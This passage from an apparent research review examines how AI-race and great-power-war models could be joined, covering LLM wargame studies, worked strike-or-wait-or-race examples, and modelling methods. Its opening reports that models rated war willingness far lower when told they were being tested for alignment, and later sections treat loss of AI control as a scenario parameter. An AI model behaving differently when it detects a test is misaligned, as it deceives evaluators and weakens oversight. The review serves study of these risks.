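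A model's behaviour in a test may not show how it would behave in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that the models were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's average went down. A model that recognises a test could therefore appear more cautious than it would be in use. The scenarios were very simple, and Chupilkin warns against treating the low scores as evidence that the models are safe for military use.

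These experiments also leave out the person who receives the advice. An official might reject an extreme recommendation or follow it because there is no time to check. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. Measuring that effect would require wargames in which some human teams have an AI adviser and others do not.

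The results also become outdated quickly. Payne published in February 2026, and by September Chupilkin was testing newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A government that wanted to know how its own system behaved would have to repeat the tests on that system, with the instructions and documents it would be given in actual use.

### As stand-ins for human leaders

Researchers could also use language models as a cheap replacement for human players, which would let them run thousands of realistic crises and avoid the small samples that limit wargames. But this works only if the models make roughly the choices that people would, and the comparisons so far are discouraging.

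In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame about a US-China conflict. According to Payne, the models also failed to distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including one on tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. The models and the students read the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each list had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would have agreed with the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

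No second group of students faced the same choices, so it is unclear how often people would have agreed with one another. Students may also be a poor guide to how heads of government would act. Still, agreement was lowest in the simulation about Arctic rivalry and highest in one about a wildfire, which is a bad sign for simulating competition between great powers.

Prompts and training data are bigger problems when a language model stands in for a human leader than when it is studied as an AI adviser. If one added sentence can lower a model's willingness to start a war by 13 points, a researcher needs a way to decide which version of the prompt represents a president. The model may also have learned what strategists wrote about nuclear war rather than how frightened leaders behave in a crisis. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models, not about the human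 behaviour that drives conflict.

The lack of real stakes also affects human wargames, since players know that nobody will die. But people have a fear of death and defeat that a model may lack. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Payne thinks this could explain why the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary option. He also suggests that the human taboo on nuclear use might break under more pressure than any crisis since 1945 has applied.

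Better models might imitate people more closely, but researchers would have to check each new one against human players. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not be enough, because people are too strange. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, identifies a further risk when a language model also acts as umpire, since it then determines both what a state attempts and what results. If the model misjudges outcomes, escalation could succeed in the game when it would fail in reality. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to test AI agents, not to inform military plans or policy.

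### What formal models could borrow

These findings are most directly useful for modelling governments that take advice from AI. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) estimated how much different facts affected the willingness of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to order an invasion. On a 100-point scale, a high chance of victory added 23 points and strong domestic support added 26. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each subtracted roughly 5 to 10. A modeller could use such numbers as the weights an AI adviser gives to each consideration.

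A closing window of opportunity is the main reason for attack in models of preventive war, but it had little effect in most scenarios. In Payne's games, however, the language models reasoned about closing windows in every game that involved a rising and a declining power. Those scenarios were about a shift in power, and at least some players were told in their instructions that their opportunity might not come again. A modeller would therefore get very different estimates from the two experiments of how strongly an AI adviser would favour preventive war.

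The weights can also change with the wording of the prompt. In Chupilkin's 2026 experiment, the chance of success had about 1.4 times as much influence as civilian casualties under the ordinary prompt, but only 0.9 times as much when the models read that they were being tested. Anyone who uses these figures in a formal model should report results for both prompts.

Payne's results could provide an estimate of the chance that a threat succeeds. If a threat brings a gain when the rival backs down and a loss otherwise, a 25 percent chance of success makes the threat worthwhile only if the gain is more than three times the loss. At 18 percent, the gain must be more than about 4.6 times the loss. But these rates come from a game in which a player who backs down loses territory, so they may not apply to AI advisers in other settings, and they are even less reliable for human leaders.

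Games with people are more useful for suggesting what a model should include. If Breakwater's players repeatedly tried export controls or covert sabotage before considering an attack, a modeller could add those options and work out when each would be a state's best choice. Researchers could then test one assumption at a time. To follow up League and Dawson's result, for example, they could instruct half the human teams to settle a dispute on their own terms and let the other half set their own goals. If the instruction made people escalate too, models of AI rivalry would need to represent governments' goals as carefully as their capabilities.

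## What a joined model would have to contain

In race models such as those of Roussel and colleagues and of Katzke and Futerman, the danger of losing control of AI is a reason for restraint. But if a model also lets a state attack a rival whose AI it fears, the same danger can lead to war.

### Strike or wait

Suppose a state is deciding whether to strike a rival's AI programme. If the strike ends the programme without a wider war, the outcome is worth 1. With probability *e* the strike escalates, at a cost of *L*, so striking is worth 1 − *eL* on average. If the state waits, the rival completes its AI. With probability *q* that AI escapes control and the state gets 0. Otherwise the state keeps *v*. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*v*, and the state strikes if

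*e* < (1 − (1 − *q*)*v*)/*L*.

Let *v* be 0.6 and *L* be 5. If the chance of losing control, *q*, is 10 percent, the state strikes when the chance of escalation is below 9.2 percent. If *q* is 30 percent, it strikes when the chance of escalation is below 11.6 percent. At a 10 percent chance of escalation, the state therefore switches from waiting to striking as the AI risk grows, once *q* passes about 17 percent.

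The state could also race. Suppose racing doubles the chance of losing control to 2*q* but gives the state an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 1. Racing is then worth (1 − 2*q*) × 0.8. With a 12 percent chance of escalation, the three options compare as follows:

| Chance of losing control, *q* | Race | Wait | Strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Race |
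| **25%** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Wait |
| **40%** | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Strike |

The state holds back only when *q* is between 20 and 33 percent. If it could not strike, the table would match the usual finding that a state stops racing once the danger is great enough.

The example leaves out a great deal:

- The strike always works, and the rival never rebuilds.
- The attacker does not go on to build similar AI itself.
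- The rival cannot hide its programme, protect it, strike first or offer a deal.
- The state knows every probability and payoff.
- The state decides once, and nothing it does changes *q*, *e* or *v*.
- Losing control counts as 0 while a strike that escalates ends at −4, so war is by far the worse outcome.
- There are no firms, allies or third powers.

Some of these simplifications matter more than others. The next table shows the highest chance of escalation at which the state would still strike, with one assumption changed at a time.

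| Assumption | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic example** | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| **The strike has an even chance of working** | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| **The state keeps 0.8 if the rival succeeds** | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| **Losing control is as bad as escalation** | 17.2% | 35.6% |
| **The attacker then builds the same AI itself** | 7.2% | 5.6% |

In the last row, greater danger makes a strike less attractive because an attacker that intends to build the same system faces the same chance of losing control. The danger lowers the value of winning as well as the value of waiting, so AI risk is a reason to attack only if the attack reduces that risk.

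### Options and costs

A joined model needs to let states choose both force and sabotage, because whether a state uses one depends on whether the other is available. Suppose sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the programme and a 2 percent chance of escalating, while a strike has a 10 percent chance of escalating. With *q* at 30 percent, sabotage is worth 0.61, compared with 0.5 for a strike and 0.42 for waiting. If the rival improves its security until sabotage works only 10 percent of the time, sabotage is worth 0.38, less than a strike, so the state strikes, an outcome Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of.

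In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider it hard to predict how vulnerable AI projects will be to sabotage. The qualitative model in *AI Sovereignty* covers a wider range of targets, including electricity, water, data and skilled workers as well as chips. The means used against them range from economic pressure to physical attack, such as Iran's targeting of data centres with drones.

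A joined model needs separate costs for war and AI failure, which the RAND game combines, because a single policy can raise one risk while lowering the other. Suppose *q* is 30 percent and a strike has a 20 percent chance of escalating. The strike is then worth 0, so the state waits. If a new hotline cut the chance of escalation to 10 percent, the state would strike. The risk of war would rise from zero to 10 percent, and the risk of losing control would fall from 30 percent to zero. Whether the hotline was a mistake depends on how much worse one disaster is than the other, a comparison that a model with one combined cost can't make.

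States may also differ in how much they would lose from ruin. Tan leaves this to later work, along with a full treatment of races with more than two players.

### Beliefs and secrets

So far the state has known the true value of *q*. In practice it would act on an estimate, and its rival would act on a guess about that estimate. Suppose the state puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent and the rival puts it at 2 percent. At a 10 percent chance of escalation, the state strikes. The rival assumes the state shares its view, so it expects the state to wait and takes no precautions. A joined model therefore needs to separate the facts, each side's beliefs about them, and each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs.

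*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect such differences to last. Some governments may see AI development as a contest that only one side can survive, while others expect something much less dramatic, and the evidence that settles who is right may arrive only after relations have broken down or somebody has built an uncontrollable system. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, but consider an attack much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better ones.

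States can also hide what they know. Suppose waiting is worth 0.9 if the rival's programme is far from success and 0.42 if it is close. A strike worth 0.5 is then the better choice only if the state is more than 83 percent sure that the programme is close. A leader near success therefore has a reason to conceal its progress, but secrecy also makes it harder for a leader years from success to prove this to a frightened rival. Gan avoids the problem by making all inspectors' findings truthful and public, and acknowledges that false or private findings would require a richer model.

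### Who takes part

Governments do not build most frontier AI themselves. A company may race when its government would prefer caution. The company's decisions then help determine *q*, while the government decides whether to negotiate or fight. Gan studies competing labs and competing governments but does not solve a game in which labs and governments respond to each other. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one rational actor, but note that American leaders also have to win elections, which may reward decisions that harm the country in the long run.

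Allies matter because they can turn a local dispute into a confrontation between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines. Other allies supply parts of the AI industry and could withhold those supplies. A model with only the United States and China would leave out both possibilities.

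Third powers also change the value of an attack. If another state has an even chance of completing the same AI after the strike, the strike is worth as little as one that fails half the time. With *q* at 30 percent, the attacker would then accept at most a 5.8 percent chance of escalation, half the figure in the basic example. Roussel and colleagues similarly note that their own model ends the race when one state succeeds, whereas in reality the loser might carry on and build a second dangerous system.

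A joined model also has to include AI's role in military decisions, which affects the chance of escalation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If such a system doubled the chance that a strike would escalate, from 10 to 20 percent, nobody in the example would strike deliberately. But if it also had a 4 percent chance of starting a war by mistake, waiting would be worth 0.2 less. AI advisers could also affect the decision to strike, since the language models in Payne's games often produced arguments for acting before an opportunity closed.

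### Changes over time

How much a state keeps if it comes second depends partly on whether the leader's discoveries spread. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma models how a temporary first-mover lead in AGI could become lasting economic dominance. Rendall and colleagues mention the opposite view, that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If diffusion raised *v* from 0.6 to 0.8, the state in the example would no longer strike at a 10 percent chance of escalation, even with *q* at 30 percent. But diffusion also means more people could lose control of a dangerous system. If it also raised *q* to 50 percent, the state would strike.

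The model needs feedback from international tension to safety because the threat of a strike can increase the danger that the strike is meant to prevent. Suppose *q* starts at 15 percent, so waiting is worth 0.51 to the state and striking is worth 0.5. The rival fears an attack anyway and skips some safety tests to finish sooner, which raises *q* to 20 percent. Waiting is now worth only 0.48, so the state strikes. Both sides would have been better off if the rival had not rushed, but the rival could not be sure that the state would wait.

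Investment responds to events too. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but a treaty could lead governments to buy fewer chips, or to buy more in case the treaty fails. If they bought more, the time needed to catch up would shorten while the treaty was still in force.

### Which numbers are available

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk. It divides the data for AI risk models into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. Experiments are better at showing that an AI system has a capability than at showing how much harm its use would do. Incident records often leave out what part AI played. Experts struggle to make good estimates when they have no data to start from.

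The table applies these distinctions to a joined model of great power rivalry.

| Quantity | Status | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Known computing power** | Measurable now | Hidden chips escape the count |
| **Gap between released AI models** | Measurable now | Secret models may be stronger |
| **Time a rival takes to match an advance** | Measurable now, for past advances | Tighter secrecy could lengthen it |
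| **Rate of military crises** | Measurable now | AI may change the rate |
| **Chance that a strike or sabotage works** | Expert judgment | Nobody can fully test it in peacetime |
| **Chance of escalation, *e*** | Expert judgment | No state has struck a nuclear rival's AI programme |
| **Cost of war, *L*** | Expert judgment | Its weight against other losses is a value judgment |
| **Chance of losing control, *q*** | Expert judgment | Experts disagree widely about systems that do not exist yet |
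| **What leaders believe** | Expert judgment | Leaders hide their views and change them |
| **Effect of tension on AI safety** | Expert judgment, with very little evidence | Several speculative steps separate the two |
| **What a state keeps if its rival wins, *v*** | Unknowable in advance | It depends on the choices of a future government |
| **Whether AI can give a decisive strategic advantage** | Unknowable in advance | It depends on future AI and on countermeasures |

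The rate of crises is measurable, but a modeller should estimate it for particular pairs of states, not for the world as a whole. Kempkey and colleagues point out that about 5 percent of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars.

Surveys often measure only something close to the required quantity. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Their answers cover all AI development over two decades, but the example requires the chance that one rival's programme escapes control if nobody attacks it.

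*v* may be the hardest value to estimate, although Patell and Guest consider how a state could influence its rival's estimate of it. A modeller can still test a range of values and report where the decision changes. For instance, with *q* at 30 percent and *e* at 10 percent, the state strikes if it expects to keep less than about 0.71.

The quantities are also related. The 12 in the table form 66 pairs, any of which might be correlated. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Here, worsening relations between the powers could raise *e* and *q* and lower *v* at once.

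### Choosing a method

In a dynamic game, states make a series of choices, and each state considers how the other will respond later. Such games suit commitment problems like the one in the two-period example. They also let states learn from each other's actions. Roussel and colleagues, whose game has a single round, expect that in a dynamic version states would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead.

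Gan's model of an agreement to pause, which joins a simulation to a game, is among the closest existing applications, but it assigns fixed values to the outcomes and leaves out renegotiation and repeated renewal of the agreement. Adding everything at once would make the game very hard to solve. Three states with five hidden yes-or-no facts each could be in 32,768 situations, and each state would need a view about which one it was in.

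Agent-based simulation avoids some of this difficulty by giving each actor rules of behaviour and simulating how they interact. The actors can be firms, allies and armies as well as governments, and they need not be rational. But the results are only as reliable as the rules, and there are few past cases to check them against. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) simulates a mainly economic rivalry in which many countries choose how much to invest, compete for market share, and may catch up or come to dominate.

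Language models can also play the actors. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each agent chooses in every round whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Sixty-five percent of the basic games ended in conflict. Letting the agents communicate reduced this to 42.5 percent. When the last round was known in advance, every game ended in conflict. These results fit the theory of repeated games, but they do not show that governments would fight at similar rates. The game also includes no AI programme that could threaten the agents, so it would need a third choice and a risk of losing control to represent competition over AI.

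System dynamics is better suited to feedback. The modeller represents quantities such as chips or skilled workers as stocks that rise and fall, and connects them in loops. In *AI Sovereignty*, demand for AI creates a shortage, which leads to investment that adds capacity after a delay. A country with plenty of chips may still stall because it lacks electricity or water. Each state can build up its own resources and degrade its rival's. So far the model consists of diagrams and hypothesised trends.

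Loops matter because they can turn a small error in one link into a large difference in the result. Suppose each percentage point added to the chance of losing control adds three points to the chance of an attack, and each point added to the chance of an attack makes the rival hurry enough to add 0.2 points to the chance of losing control. An initial rise of one point in the chance of losing control then adds another 0.6 points, which add 0.36, and so on until the total is 2.5 points. If hurrying added 0.3 points instead of 0.2, the total would be 10. System dynamics handles anticipation less naturally, because its quantities usually respond to past and present conditions and not to what a rival is expected to do.

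A Bayesian network represents events as points joined by arrows, with a probability for each event given the events that lead to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes in words a simple chain from an AI race to international tension to war. Suppose a race raises the chance of high tension from 20 to 50 percent, and war has a 10 percent chance under high tension and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The chance of war is then 2.8 percent without a race and 5.5 percent with one. If analysts later observed high tension, they could update the chance of war to 10 percent.

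*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) compares Bayesian networks with statistical regression and with the combined forecasts of groups of people. An algorithm can learn the arrows between events from data, or an expert can draw them. For AI and great power war, experts would have to draw most of them. The network also cannot contain a loop, so tension cannot feed back into the race unless the modeller adds a new copy of each event for every period. The number of probabilities also grows quickly with the number of causes, and an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024.

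None of these methods meets all the requirements alone. A reasonable design would use system dynamics to track computing power, safety and tension, and would solve a small dynamic game at each step to determine whether the states race, pause, sabotage or strike. Bayesian methods could update what each state believes about the other. The modeller would have to keep the game small, with perhaps two great powers and one ally or firm at a time, and check whether adding another player changed the result.

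### A joined account without equations

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, already joins many of these parts in words. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, how good a state's best AI is at that research becomes the single factor driving every important capability. Superpowers then race for superintelligence. If an overwhelming advantage proves feasible, the race has three possible outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, a laggard attacks and starts a great power war, or humanity loses control of AI.

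Laggards attack when they realise that they are going to lose and have one last chance to act. They can realise this only if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader is bad at hiding it. The strike-or-wait example supports this reasoning, since concealment can keep a laggard below the 83 percent confidence it needs to attack. The example also adds a second motive, because a laggard might attack to prevent a loss of control even if it expected the winner to treat it well.

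If a race can end only in war, domination or loss of control, anything that makes war less likely without stopping the race must make at least one of the other two more likely. Suppose the chance of war is 30 percent, and half of all races that finish without a war end in loss of control. The chance of losing control is then 35 percent. If better concealment cut the chance of war to 10 percent without changing that share, the chance of losing control would rise to 45 percent.

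Amadori and colleagues give more attention to smaller countries than most formal models do. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably find replacements within a few years. Some middle powers could threaten nuclear retaliation, but their red lines would be vague, and the threat would leave no room for a gradual response. Others might ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron would have to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a great power war and then respect its ally's independence. If the chances of these four outcomes were 50, 80, 80 and 70 percent, each given the ones before, the wager would succeed 22 percent of the time.

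The weakest point is the reliance on a single factor, AI research. If electricity, factories or military training limit what a state can do with better AI, a lead in AI research might not bring dominance, and a laggard would have less reason to attack. Amadori and colleagues say they cannot offer detailed forecasts if AI progress levels off earlier. A formal version could vary the strength of this factor to find the point at which a laggard stops attacking. It could also drop the assumption that states reach no agreement, and test whether one would survive the same pressures.

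### The dispute over false precision

A joined model would need many numbers that nobody can measure, and critics can fairly object that its output would look more reliable than it is. For this reason, Kempkey and colleagues declined to put numbers on the path from smaller wars to loss of control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours quantification but warns that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident partly because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails. A rival government's responses are harder to list because it can invent new ones.

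The usual reply is that verbal arguments contain the same assumptions less visibly. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate four possible futures on several risks. They rate light regulation "high" for loss of control and "mid" for war, and a world of mutual sabotage threats the reverse. To choose between the two, readers must judge for themselves how much worse "high" is than "mid" and which disaster is worse, so two readers could agree with every rating and still choose differently.

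Jackson and colleagues add that building a model is useful even before all the numbers are known, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that using a range of values for each quantity prevents the false precision of a single estimate. Touzet and colleagues describe Monte Carlo simulation, a standard way to work with such ranges, in which a computer draws values from them thousands of times.

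The strike-or-wait example shows how much this helps. If *L* stays at 5 while *e* ranges from 0 to 20 percent, *q* from 0 to 40 percent and *v* from 0.2 to 1, with all values in each range equally likely, the state strikes in 52 percent of cases. This figure is the share of these invented assumptions under which striking is better for the state than waiting, not the probability of an attack.

The simulation is more useful for finding which quantity matters most. Moving *e* from the bottom of its range to the top cuts the share of cases with a strike from 100 percent to zero. Doing the same with *v* cuts the share from 84 to 20 percent, and with *q* raises it from 40 to 64 percent. Within these ranges, a researcher would learn more by studying escalation than by refining estimates of AI risk. Different ranges could change this ranking, but a researcher could hardly have reached it by verbal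 argument alone.

Ranges do not protect against a model with the wrong structure. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from limited data, from approximation error, which comes from the model itself. More sampling from the first model would not reveal that, if the attacker goes on to build the same AI, the share of cases with a strike falls from 52 to 32 percent and a higher *q* now makes an attack less likely.

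The objection is therefore strong against publishing a single probability of war, or a range that covers only one version of the model, but much weaker against using a model to find thresholds and contradictions. Verbal arguments that AI risk makes states cautious and that it makes them attack can both sound convincing. The equations show that the disagreement depends partly on what the attacker would do after a successful strike, which intelligence agencies and diplomats can investigate.
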